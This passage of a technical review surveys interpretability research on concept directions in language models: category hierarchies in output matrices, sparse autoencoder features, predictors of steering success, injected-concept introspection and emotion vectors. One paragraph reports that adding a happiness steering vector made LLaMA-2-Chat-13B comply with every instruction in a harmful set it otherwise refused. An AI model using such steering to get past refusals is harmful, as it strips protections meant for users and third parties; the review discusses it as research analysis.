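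The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of a category and 0 for other words. Held-out members scored close to 1 on average, and random words scored close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the token vectors among the words, held-out members also scored close to 0. The output matrix therefore contains a direction for most of these categories, and the direction works for words that weren't used to compute it.

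They also tested whether changing a broad category affects the narrower ones within it. Adding a vector that runs from plants to animals raised the log-odds of an animal word over a plant word by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log-odds of a reptile word over a mammal word changed by only −0.06 on average, so the vector barely shifted the balance between the two groups. But the standard deviation was 1.22, so for a typical pair of words, such as one particular lizard and one particular mammal, the odds changed by a factor of about three in one direction or the other.

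This experiment generated no text. Adding a vector at the last step has the same effect for every prompt, and that effect can be calculated with simple arithmetic on the output matrix. The experiment therefore shows how the matrix arranges words, but not how earlier layers detect that a text is about an animal.

### Random words give similar pictures

A blog post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, applied the same code to categories that shouldn't have any such structure. It used five ChatGPT-generated lists of about a hundred unrelated words each, one of which starts with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The plots for these lists looked much like those for animals, with right angles and polytopes in the same places. The plot for a list of emotion words was similar, and joy seemed to be at right angles to sadness even though the two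 are opposites.

The polytopes are easier to explain, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and almost any four vectors in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions meet that condition. One commenter repeated the analysis with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and again found polytopes, although their corners were closer to the centre than those for animals. A polytope is therefore not evidence of a meaningful category unless someone also measures its size or how tightly the words cluster at its corners.

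The right angles need more care. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues develop the objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They argue that whitening pushes all token vectors towards right angles, after which any made-up hierarchy obeys the theory. Suppose the tokens a, b and c have perpendicular vectors of length 1. Call all three "bleggs", and call a on its own a "lant". The blegg vector is (a + b + c)/3 and the lant vector is a. Then

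blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

which is the relation between animal and mammal, for categories that mean nothing. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum of the three vectors, for which the relation fails. The average, which Park and colleagues' definition requires, restores it.) They also got similar plots from an untrained output matrix filled with random numbers.

Park, the first author of the original paper, replied in a comment that the joy plot had been made without estimating a vector for joy. When he estimated one from the same word lists, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference of the two was 0.68. For two unrelated vectors of equal length, these cosines would be 0 and 0.71. The plot was therefore misleading, but the new numbers don't make joy and sadness look like opposites either. According to the post, Park's team argued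 that some contexts make both "joy" and "sad" more likely, as "I felt a sudden…" presumably does. The negative cosines between joy and sadness in Claude don't contradict this, because Sofroniew and colleagues had first subtracted what all the emotions share.

Park agreed that the first version of the paper lacked baselines, and the later version adds several. In one, the researchers replace each category's parent with a random category. If the vectors were all at right angles to one another just because the space has many dimensions, the cosine between "child minus parent" and "parent" would be about −0.71 for vectors of equal length, because the difference contains the parent with a minus sign. The cosines were far from zero for random parents but close to zero for true parents, which high dimensionality alone can't explain.

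Another baseline is relevant to the bleggs. When the token vectors were shuffled, the right angles remained as long as each child's words were a subset of its parent's. Park and colleagues then drew a separate 70% of the words for each category, so the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The shuffled categories gave cosines of about −0.2, while the real ones stayed near zero. If the token vectors were perpendicular and the parent had three times as many words as the child, the cosine would be −0.19, almost the same as for the shuffled categories.

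The reply therefore answers the objection for real categories, but the result that still stands may not add much. It holds because an animal vector computed from some animal words has about the same dot product with the animal words left out of the computation, which the held-out test had already shown.

### Word statistics produce the same geometry

Even if the right angles are real, they might be weak evidence of how the model uses categories. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) derives them from how often words appear near each other. Words close together in WordNet tend to co-occur more often than chance, and this excess falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them. In the fitted curve, each extra step multiplies the excess by 0.29.

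They prove that if the excess depends only on this distance, word vectors built from the excess separate broad categories before narrower ones. For the words organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish, the first component has the same sign for every word, the second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. With the fitted curve, the plant-animal component accounts for about 1.5 times as much variance as the bird-fish component.

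Nava and Wyart compared this prediction with vectors from word2vec, an older method, and with Gemma 2B's output matrix, using thousands of 15-word hierarchies. Both matched the prediction much better than shuffled words did. They then repeated Park and colleagues' test on vectors built from the fitted curve, without a language model. The "child minus parent" vector was again nearly at right angles to the parent vector.

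So the arrangement of animal, mammal and dog in the output matrix doesn't require a special mechanism for hierarchies, or even the ability to process sentences. Averaged word vectors posed a similar problem for emotion clusters. But the study leaves out words with more than one meaning, which a model can't handle just by reproducing word statistics. For example, the tendency of "dog" to occur near "animal" doesn't help a model interpret "hot dog".

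### Categories in the middle layers

The output matrix contains one fixed vector per token, so it can't represent anything in context or any name that takes several tokens. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for categories in the middle layers instead. They used places, people, organisations, research topics and organisms, taking the organisms from Park and colleagues' data.

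Their method estimates how the later activation for a parent, such as "mammal", responds to small changes in the earlier activation for a child, such as "dolphin". They average this response over many examples and invert it, which gives a direction for each parent among the activations of its children. To check that the method generalises, they estimated the response on some branches of each hierarchy and tested on others. They kept only cases where the model chose the right parent in a multiple-choice question.

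To test use, they subtracted the old parent's direction at every layer and added a new one. An edit counted as a success if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one. The results for organisms were:

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction picks the right parent | 90% | 75% | 81% | 80% |
| Edit succeeds | 65% | 53% | 35% | 12% |

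The directions contain information about particular parents. Shuffling the parent labels within each level lowered accuracy from 74–84% to under 2% across all five domains. In Llama 3.1 8B, the real directions succeeded in changing the answer 56% of the time, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length.

But this measure of success is lenient, because the model can still rank a third category highest. After the edits in Llama 3.1 8B, the new parent ranked first among all the options only 31% of the time, up from 1% before. In Qwen3 14B, the same kind of direction identifies organisms well but hardly steers the model's answers about them. The same gap between reading and steering appeared with utility, so a good detector for dogs might not work for steering either.

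Results here also depend on how the vector is computed. In Llama 3.1 8B, averaging the activations of a parent category's children gave an accuracy of 40% and an edit success rate of 16%, compared with 75% and 56% for the new method. A dog vector made by simple averaging may therefore fail even if the model has a better one.

The directions can confuse what something is with the context it appears in. In Llama 3.1 8B, they correctly place the dolphin among the cetaceans, the group that includes whales, but place it among the fish instead of the mammals. This may be because dolphins and fish appear in many of the same texts.

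### Why a sparse autoencoder might have no dog feature

All these studies start from a list of categories. A sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild activations from a few features at a time, might find a dog feature without such a list. Whether it does depends partly on how often dogs appear in the training data.

Suppose that a concept adds a vector of length s to the activation on a fraction p of all tokens. Without a feature for the concept, the autoencoder has an error of s² on each of those tokens. With a feature of strength f, the cost is (s − f)² + λf, where λ is the penalty on active features. The best strength is f = s − λ/2, and the average saving over all tokens is

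p(s − λ/2)²

An autoencoder with a limited number of features should use them for the concepts whose features reduce its loss the most. When λ is small, a concept that is 100 times rarer than another has to add a vector 10 times as long to reduce the loss as much. "Dog" should therefore get a feature before "spaniel", and a larger dictionary should reach rarer breeds. This fits Olah's argument that even 13 million features cover only a small part of what a model represents. So if an autoencoder has no feature for a rare breed, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent that breed.

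An autoencoder with room for more features can combine broad and narrow concepts into one feature instead of just adding narrow features below the broad ones. For example, a text about a dog might produce the activation (2, 2, 2), with animal, mammal and dog each contributing 2 along separate axes. An autoencoder with one feature per axes needs a total strength of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. A single feature along (1, 1, 1) rebuilds the same activation with a strength of √12, or about 3.5, so the penalty on total strength favours it.

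If the autoencoder learns this feature, its animal and mammal features do not activate on texts about dogs. Researchers call this *feature absorption*. The animal feature may still activate on texts about cats, eagles and salmon, and someone who reads a sample of those texts would reasonably label it "animals" without noticing the exception. In *feature splitting*, several narrow features in a larger dictionary replace a broad feature in a small one. The larger dictionary might have features for dogs, cats and horses but none for mammals.

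The model is the same in either case. The direction (2, 0, 0) still has a dot product of 4 with the dog text, so a probe for animals would work on that text even though the animal feature fails.

Park and colleagues point out that the vectors for animal, mammal and bird overlap heavily, which could make them hard for an autoencoder to separate. They suggest using animal, "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal" instead. These overlap less, but a standard sparse autoencoder may not find them, because its training penalises the total strength of the features it uses. Suppose a text about mammals in general has the activation (2, 2, 0). Rebuilding it from animal and "mammal minus animal" takes a total strength of 2 + 2 = 4, while a single mammal feature along (1, 1, 0) takes only √8, or about 2.8. To find the vectors that overlap less, the autoencoder would need a different training objective,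 such as one that accounts for the hierarchy.

Features for related things seem to end up near one another. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *The Geometry of Concepts* that features which tend to be active together also cluster in space, far more than in a random arrangement. A dog feature may well be near cat and pet features, which is another reason to test a dog vector against them.

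### The same concept in other sentences, models and languages

A dog direction is most useful if it stays the same from one context to another. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured how much context changes a concept's representation. They put each of about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept", and into five others, each about the word's category, appearance, typical situations, emotional associations or general facts. For each word, they subtracted its activation in the neutral sentence from its activation in each of the others.

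They conclude that every concept moves in its own direction and that no single vector captures the change. However, the shifts could still share a sizeable common part. The spread they report means that a word's shift was typically 38 to 50 degrees away from the average shift, while unrelated directions in so many dimensions would be about 90 degrees apart. A fixed steering vector would therefore capture part, but not all, of the change for most words.

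Shifts for concrete words were closer to the average direction than shifts for abstract words, with correlations of −0.21 to −0.41 between concreteness and distance from the average. By this measure, a vector for "dog" should work slightly better across contexts than one for "nostalgia", but correlations this small allow many exceptions.

The pattern of shifts was similar across models. Hu and colleagues predicted how held-out words would move in Llama, Ministral and Gemma models by averaging the shifts of other words in the same model, giving more weight to words that had moved similarly in Qwen2.5-7B. The predictions were more accurate than those made with random weights or random vectors. The arrangement of the words also matched across models, with a CKA above 0.7 at matching depths for most pairs. Models resembled each other more than they resembled word2vec or GloVe, and scrambling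 the sentences reduced the match. Word statistics may explain the output matrix, but they don't seem to fully explain the similarities between models when they process words in context.

All of the words were English, so the study doesn't show whether "dog" and the French "chien" share a direction. The closest evidence is about emotions. Reichman and colleagues found that their average directions were similar in several languages. A comparable test for dogs would compute a dog vector from English prompts and check whether a French story about a spaniel scores higher on it than the same story about a cat.

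## Which concepts have a usable direction

The methods for computing a concept's vector will produce one for any concept, but adding it to the activations doesn't always change what the model writes. Researchers have steered models towards happiness, dogs and Paris, but the same methods barely affect whether a model calls a number odd or even. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 look for properties that distinguish the concepts that can be steered from those that can't.

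### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts were the labels of sparse autoencoder features, such as "terms related to programming errors and error handling". GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that express each concept, and Gemma's replies to other instructions served as texts without it. The test also included texts that use a related word in a different sense, like the hot dog texts in the test for dogs.

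To measure steering, the researchers added each vector while the model followed ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept, the same for following the instruction, and the same for being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply with 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a reply with a 0 on any of them scores 0.

| Method | Detection (chance is 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
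|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| LAT, the method of Zou and colleagues | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Autoencoder feature with that label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference of averages and the probe detect concepts equally well, but the difference of averages steers more than twice as well. Choosing an autoencoder feature that detects a concept better didn't improve steering. The same gap between detection and steering appeared with utility, but here it is averaged over hundreds of concepts.

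The steering scores are low even for the difference of averages. Its average of 0.239 is what would result if about one reply in six scored 1.5 and the rest scored zero. The model writes about these concepts when prompted, so the low scores are not due to missing concepts.

The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because simple word counts reach 0.914. LAT's poor result may be weak evidence about LAT as Zou and colleagues used it. They compared activations at the last token of a template that named the concept, while Wu and colleagues paired random tokens from the texts, which differ in many ways besides the concept.

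Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark was unfair to sparse autoencoders because the automatic labels were poor. They labelled the features of Gemma-2-9B's autoencoders using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". A feature got a tag if it was active on many tokens in posts with that tag and on few tokens elsewhere. They filtered out rare tags and features with little direct effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that scored about 0.6 on this model in AxBench. Prompting was still better.

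The two results are compatible because the studies had different aims. Wu and colleagues started with a list of concepts and needed a vector for each, while Jørgensen and Hansen searched for the features and topics that matched best. Their search showed that some concepts have a feature that steers well, but dogs may not be one of them.

### Whether the output matrix can read the concept

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a way to find out in advance. It uses the logit lens and works as follows:

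1. Collect prompts whose correct answer is a single token, such as "Paris is the capital of". At each layer, apply the output matrix to the activation at the last token. The share of prompts for which the correct answer comes out on top, ahead of every other token in the vocabulary, is the *lens accuracy*.
2. Train a small neural network to correct the activation before the output matrix reads it, and measure the accuracy again. This nonlinear probe can find answers that are present in the activation but that the output matrix can't yet read.
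3. Subtract the first accuracy from the second to get the *probe gap*.

For arithmetic problems in Gemma-2-2B, the nonlinear probe found the answer 87% of the time at layer 19, where the lens's accuracy was still zero. At layer 23, the probe's accuracy was 89% and the lens's was 69%.

Billa uses these numbers to distinguish three cases. If even the nonlinear probe fails, the layer doesn't yet contain the answer, and no steering method can work there. If the probe succeeds but the lens fails, the information is present, but adding a difference of averages has no useful effect. If both succeed, this simple steering method should work.

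A probe can find a direction in the final activation that has no effect on the output, depending on the output matrix. Suppose the matrix has the vector (1, 0) for "even" and (−1, 0) for "odd", and the final activation is (0, 1) for even numbers and (0, −1) for odd ones. A probe can separate the two groups perfectly using the second entry. But both words score zero in both cases, and adding the difference (0, 2) to an odd number's activation leaves the scores unchanged. The argument is strict only for the final activation, because the rest of the network could still convert the second entry into the first after an earlier layer.

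To compare concepts fairly, Billa built 25 families of prompts with two possible answers each and similar wording, of which 24 could be used for steering. For each family, the steering vector was the difference between the average activations for the two answers. Billa added it to prompts with the other answer and measured how much the probability of the target word rose. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-2B, each at its best layer:

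| Possible answers | Lens accuracy | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 0.411 | 0.198 |
| metal / wood | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| solid / liquid | 0.210 | 0.146 |
| mammal / bird | 0.415 | 0.132 |
| plant / animal | 0.489 | 0.038 |
| positive / negative | 0.131 | 0.019 |
| even / odd | 0.265 | 0.006 |
| dangerous / safe | 0.000 | 0.001 |

Across all families, the rank correlation between lens accuracy and the effect of steering was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards a continent raised the probability of the target by 0.77. Concepts also seem to rank similarly across models. Lens accuracy in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted the effect of steering in Llama-3.1-8B with a correlation of 0.85.

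Much of this correlation comes from concepts that the lens can't read and that don't steer the model. Among families with a lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B, but stayed at or above 0.84 in the other three models. In these two smaller models, the measure is therefore better at ruling out concepts than at ranking the rest.

Parity (even or odd) is an exception, since its lens accuracy is higher than that of solid/liquid but its vector hardly steers the model. The measured accuracy of 0.265 may be misleading, because a layer that favoured "even" on half of all prompts, regardless of the number in them, would be right a quarter of the time. The steering vector for parity is also only about an eighth as long as the one for continents. When Billa applied the output matrix to each vector, "odd" ranked below 13,000 other tokens, while the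 target continent ranked third.

In many cases, a concept may well have a direction at a layer with a probe gap, but not one that the output matrix uses, so the gap doesn't have to be the sign of nonlinear encoding that Billa describes. A trained linear probe could tell the target answer from the others more than 93% of the time at every layer, including early layers where steering did nothing. For geography questions at layer 22, a learned linear correction raised the lens accuracy from 0.26 to 0.70.

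The measure also covers only single-token answers, which matters for emotions. "Positive" and "negative" score poorly in the table, although Tigges and colleagues found a clear sentiment direction in several models. Billa's test measures whether the vector makes the model say the word "positive", while most sentiment steering is meant to produce cheerful text, which need not contain that word. Similarly, a dog vector could lead to a story about a spaniel without making "dog" the next word. Billa suggests adding up the probabilities of all words that fit a concept, but hasn't tested this systematically. In a trial with refusal, which isn't a single word, Billa replaced lens accuracy with how well a direction separated harmful from harmless requests, and this also tracked the effect of steering across layers.

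### Whether the examples agree on a direction

Other predictors use only the activations from which the vector is computed. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using questions with two possible answers, such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each question, Braun recorded the activation with the desired answer filled in and subtracted the activation with the other answer filled in. The steering vector was the average of 250 such differences.

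On new questions, steering pushed about a third of the answers the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% for the most reliably steered behaviour to 50% for the least, so steering can work on average and still fail on many questions.

Behaviours steered well when their differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions. Braun measured this agreement as the average cosine between each difference and the steering vector. Agreement also affects the length of the steering vector, which is the average of the differences, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. The individual differences were typically about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If the differences for a behaviour all have similar lengths, these ratios correspond to average cosines of about 0.5 and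 less than 0.25, so even for the most steerable behaviours a typical difference was about 60 degrees away from the steering vector.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = |μ|² / (V₊ + V₋)

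where μ is the difference of averages, and V₊ and V₋ are the variances of the two groups, added up over all entries of the activations. For the four happy and sad texts used earlier, μ = (3, 1), so |μ|² is 10. Each group has a total variance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, which gives a ratio of 10/2.5 = 4.

The researchers measured steerability by how fast the model's preference for the desired answer grows as the vector gets stronger. Its correlation with the ratio was 0.76 over all models, datasets and layers, and 0.74 after controlling for either layer or dataset. The ratio therefore accounts for about 58% of the variance in steerability, so steerability can still differ considerably from what the ratio predicts.

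They then used artificial data, in which they knew a concept's true direction, to see why the ratio works. The ratio correlated strongly (0.91) with how closely the computed vector matched the true direction, more weakly (−0.33) with the number of other active features, and not at all with how much the features' directions overlapped. At least in this setting, a low ratio mostly meant that the method had found the wrong direction.

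The signal-to-noise ratio and Braun's cosine measure nearly the same thing. If the variation within each group is random and at right angles to μ, a typical difference between two texts has a squared length of |μ|² + V₊ + V₋, and its cosine with μ is

cos = √(SNR / (1 + SNR))

A cosine of 0.5 then corresponds to a ratio of 1/3, and a cosine of 0.25 to a ratio of 1/15. The two texts in a real pair usually share a question, which removes some of the noise, so the cosine can be higher than the formula predicts.

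Both measures can also rise without any improvement in steering. Braun compared seven ways of writing the prompts. Adding an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour made the differences agree much more closely, so ten examples were usually enough for a stable vector. But no type of prompt steered clearly better than the others. Some of the extra agreement probably came from the instruction itself, just as the extra request in the dog prompts may have added something unrelated to dogs. Agreement is therefore much more useful for comparing behaviours, using prompts of the same form, than for comparing types of prompt. Bas and Novak (2025) also found that separation between the two groups doesn't consistently predict steering.

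The same comparison casts some doubt on the idea that each concept has a single direction. Vectors derived from different types of prompt for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they worked about equally well on average and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

### What the predictors have in common

Whether a concept has a usable direction depends on how well the *average difference* between texts with and without the concept approximates the change a particular text needs. Braun's cosine and the signal-to-noise ratio check this against the example texts, and lens accuracy checks whether the change reaches the output. A concept doesn't score well on these measures just because a boundary separates the two sets of texts. Logistic regression separated some behaviours in Braun's data with minimal overlap, but they still steered badly, and Billa's linear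 probe did well at layers where steering failed.

A concept can pass one check and fail the other. In the "even" and "odd" example, all the differences are (0, 2), so they agree perfectly, but they can't be read out through the output matrix. Using both checks would probably predict steering better than using either alone, though the three studies didn't apply both to the same concepts.

All three also measure success by the scores of one or two tokens, and none includes fear or dogs. A rough comparison is possible for sentiment. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the sentiment direction typically had a cosine of 0.41 to 0.55 with the difference in activations between a single pair of good and bad texts. That is close to the values for Braun's most steerable behaviours, although the models, layers and texts were different. The same calculation for "afraid" against "angry" would take little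 work, since it needs only the activations that researchers have already recorded to compute the vectors.

### Whether the model can name the concept

A vector might also be usable in that the model can report which concept it stands for. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the vector for a known concept to a model's activations and examined how this changed the model's reports about its own state. *Introspection or entropy?*, a blog post that re-examines the effect in open models, gives the example of adding a vector for "oceans" and then asking the model whether it notices any injected thoughts. In Lindsey's experiments, at the layer and strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 said yes and named the right concept on about 20% of trials.

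A model's failure to name an injected concept is weak evidence against the vector. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models detected injected vectors at moderate rates without false alarms, and did best in the assistant role they were trained for. They attribute this ability largely to post-training. A model without that training might therefore fail to report "oceans" even if the vector makes it write about the sea.

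When large open models guess wrong, they tend to name common, concrete words such as "apple". "Dog" is also common and concrete, so a model could sometimes name it correctly by luck. A fair test would control for this by counting how often the model answers "dog" when the researcher has injected something else. This control should matter less for a word like "nostalgia", which a model is less likely to guess.

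### Weekdays, months and other circles

For some concepts, a single direction leaves out something even if the researcher computes it perfectly. The circle of weekdays in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* is one example, and the months form another. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). A projection on the Monday direction gives:

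| Monday | Tuesday, Sunday | Wednesday, Saturday | Thursday, Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |

This reading distinguishes Monday from the other days but doesn't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. A second direction at right angles to the first would separate those two, since it gives 0.78 for Tuesday and −0.78 for Sunday.

Steering "one day later" is harder. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is still closer to Thursday than to any other day and has moved slightly back towards Wednesday. Moving each day to the next requires a rotation by a seventh of a turn, and adding a fixed vector cannot do that for all seven days.

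But steering towards a particular day still works, so in this picture "Monday" has a usable direction even though "the next day" does not. Adding 3 times the Monday vector to Thursday gives (2.10, 0.43), which points in almost the same direction as Monday. Adding it to any of the other days also gives a result closest to Monday.

Billa's results fit this. One set of prompts asked for the next item in sequences of weekdays, months and letters, with "November" as the steering target. At the best layer, steering raised the probability of "November" by 0.35, the largest effect among the five sets of this kind. Only ten prompts had that answer, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a month can evidently have a usable direction even if the months together form a circle.

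### Emotions on a curved surface

Emotions may have a similar problem. *Meandering on Manifolds*, a 2026 post from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that Llama-3.1-8B represents emotions along a curved structure. The researchers gave the model short stories and recorded the activation at the end of each sentence. Separately, they asked it after each sentence to rate from 0 to 10 how much happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust the story contained so far. They then fitted a curved surface to the activations, and each story's activations move along this surface as its mood changes.

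*Stories in Space* (2026), the paper behind the post, treats each point on such a path as a *belief state*, the probability of each of the six emotions given the story so far. A sentence about footsteps in an empty house might move some probability from happiness to fear.

This framework allows the surface to be flat. It would be flat if the activation were the sum of the six emotion vectors weighted by their probabilities, because a story that was half fear and half sadness would then lie midway between those two vectors. On a curved surface, mixed stories lie off the straight line. The post shows the centres of the six emotions in a UMAP plot, where their arrangement resembles human ratings of valence and arousal. This is weak evidence of curvature, because UMAP can bend a flat arrangement and the plot has only six points. The post doesn't compare the curved surface with a flat one, which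 would show how much the curvature matters. Choi and Weber found only modest nonlinearity in the emotion representations they studied.

### When directions overlap

Steering can be unpredictable even when every concept has a fixed direction. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the assumption that concepts are fixed directions but drop the assumption that independent concepts are at right angles. Some directions must overlap, because a model has more concepts than its activations have dimensions.

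The cylinder in the name applies to a single text. Its axis runs from the text's activation to the activation of a fluent version that expresses the concept. A steering vector computed from many other texts won't point exactly along this axis, so part of it points sideways. The sideways part may contain more of the target concept, which helps, or more of other concepts, which interferes. Gao and colleagues call the helpful sideways directions "sensitive sectors". Because each text has its own axis and mixture of concepts, the same vector can work on one text and fail on another.

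They tested this on 100 concepts from AxBench in Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. As they had predicted, shrinking the sideways part made the concept appear only at higher strengths but kept the output coherent for longer. So a vector aimed exactly along the axis isn't the best choice for making the concept appear at the lowest possible strength.

Gao and colleagues also checked whether texts with similar axes respond alike. For each concept, they compared the cosine between two texts' axes with the difference in the strength at which the concept first appeared, and found almost no correlation (−0.034). They conclude that the helpful sideways directions can't be predicted from the axis, and they prove that different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis.

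The proof does not rule out other predictors of the outcome, such as the activation itself, which contains more information than the axis. The correlation could also be near zero because the measurement is noisy. A language model judged whether each reply expressed the concept, and a single borderline judgement can change the strength at which the concept is first detected.

### A single direction as a local approximation

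The usual reply to these findings is that a straight line can closely approximate a short piece of a curve. Suppose a model represents increasing fear along a quarter of a circle, with calm at (1, 0), mild fear at (0.71, 0.71) and terror at (0, 1). Subtracting calm from terror gives the direction (−1, 1). The dot products of the three points with this direction are −1, 0 and 1, so a single direction ranks the three levels of fear correctly and puts mild fear exactly in the middle.

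Steering is less accurate than reading. Adding half the difference between terror and calm to a calm text's activation gives (0.5, 0.5), which has the right angle for mild fear but is 29% closer to the centre of the circle. No text in the example has such an activation, and later layers may not process it well. If the scale from calm to terror covered 30 degrees of the circle instead of 90, the error would be only 3%. Curvature therefore affects steering more than reading, and large pushes more than small ones. This is consistent with detection generally being easier than steering, though many of the failures above have other causes.

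Researchers could measure how well the approximation holds for fear. They could write stories in which the same character is calm, uneasy or terrified, then compute one vector from calm to uneasy and another from uneasy to terrified. If fear lies along a straight line, the two vectors should have a cosine near 1, after allowing for noise. On the quarter circle above, the cosine would be 0.71, so the best direction for making a calm text uneasy would differ by 45 degrees from the best direction for making an uneasy text terrified.

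## Whether an emotion direction shows a state of the model

Zou and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write second-person scenarios meant to provoke an emotion in the model reading them. They concluded from their steering results that a model can track its "own" emotional responses. Steering also changed whether the model complied with requests, not just its tone. LLaMA-2-Chat-13B refused every instruction in a harmful set, both without steering and with a sadness vector added, but complied with all of them when the researchers added a happiness vector.

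That doesn't require the model to be in a good mood. A reply that opens with delight at being able to help is unlikely to continue as a refusal, so the vector could have done all this by changing the first few words. A high reading on an emotion vector could reflect any of these:

- the emotion of whoever wrote the text
- the emotion of a character in it
- the emotion of the user
- the tone of the reply that the model is about to write
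- the emotion that a situation would normally provoke, even if nobody in the text feels it

In most texts several of these coincide, so separating them takes texts written for the purpose.

### The user and the reply

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differs from the one a sensible reply would express. One user has put their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. Another has had chest pains for weeks and is sure they're nothing serious. Every message ends with "What do you think?"

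The researchers compared the emotion readings at the full stop before that question with the readings at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The correlation was only 0.11. The "loving" reading rose at the colon in all eight cases, whatever the user was feeling.

They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over those tokens. These averages had a correlation of 0.87 with the readings at the colon and 0.59 with the readings at the end of the user's message. So the reading just before a reply seems to be mostly about the tone of that reply.

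The 0.87 may be somewhat inflated, because if "loving" is high at every colon and in every reply, the two sets of readings will correlate even if the readings at the colon don't predict how one reply differs from another. Subtracting each emotion's average over the eight messages would remove this effect. The three correlations could all come from the same readings only if the reply's readings were almost exactly a weighted sum of the other two sets, so the researchers probably computed the 0.11 from a different selection of readings.

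### Characters and speakers

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 texts, including the one about the calm friend, to test whether the model keeps different people's emotions separate. When a later sentence mentioned both people again, the vector for each person's emotion became active where that person was mentioned, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model evidently stores which emotion belongs to whom and retrieves it when that person is mentioned again.

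If the model had emotions of its own, it might have emotion vectors that work only for the Assistant. The researchers looked for such vectors in dialogues where a human and an AI assistant were each randomly assigned an emotion, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. They computed vectors for each speaker's emotion, once from the human's turns and once from the assistant's turns, which gave four sets.

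The vectors for the human's emotion during the human's turns were very similar to those for the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turns. The model seems to use one set of directions for whoever is speaking and another for the other party. For a given emotion, the two directions are nearly at right angles, but both sets arrange the emotions in much the same way, with joy near excitement and far from grief. The original vectors from the stories are closer to the present speaker's set, so measuring only the story vectors during the assistant's turn will miss much of what the model represents about the user's feelings.

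Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave nearly the same vectors. This is fairly strong evidence against a special set of directions for the Assistant, at least of a kind this method can find. But a model wrote these dialogues from prompts that assigned the assistant's emotions, so they may not be the best place to look for emotions the Assistant has without being told to. Sofroniew and colleagues say they can't rule out having missed Assistant-specific representations.

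### The search for a lasting state

When Claude writes a story, the emotion vectors follow the characters' emotions, and they may go back to the Assistant's when the story ends. A person who gets terrible news, by contrast, stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

Sofroniew and colleagues therefore tried to find a different direction, one that would show a speaker's emotion at every token, including when the speaker is talking about something else. This was the purpose of the 15-emotion classifier that did badly on ordinary documents. In the dialogues used to train it, a preamble describes a character's emotional state, and the researchers varied how that state relates to what the character then says. Its accuracy on held-out dialogues differed between these conditions:

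| What the character does | Accuracy (chance is 6.7%) |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

Even on neutral topics, where the emotion has no bearing on the conversation, the classifier was right almost six times as often as chance. These numbers would look like good evidence for a lasting state if the preamble did not allow a simpler explanation. If it was still part of the input, attention heads could have copied a trace of the described emotion to later tokens, and that trace would have been enough for the classifier to identify the emotion.

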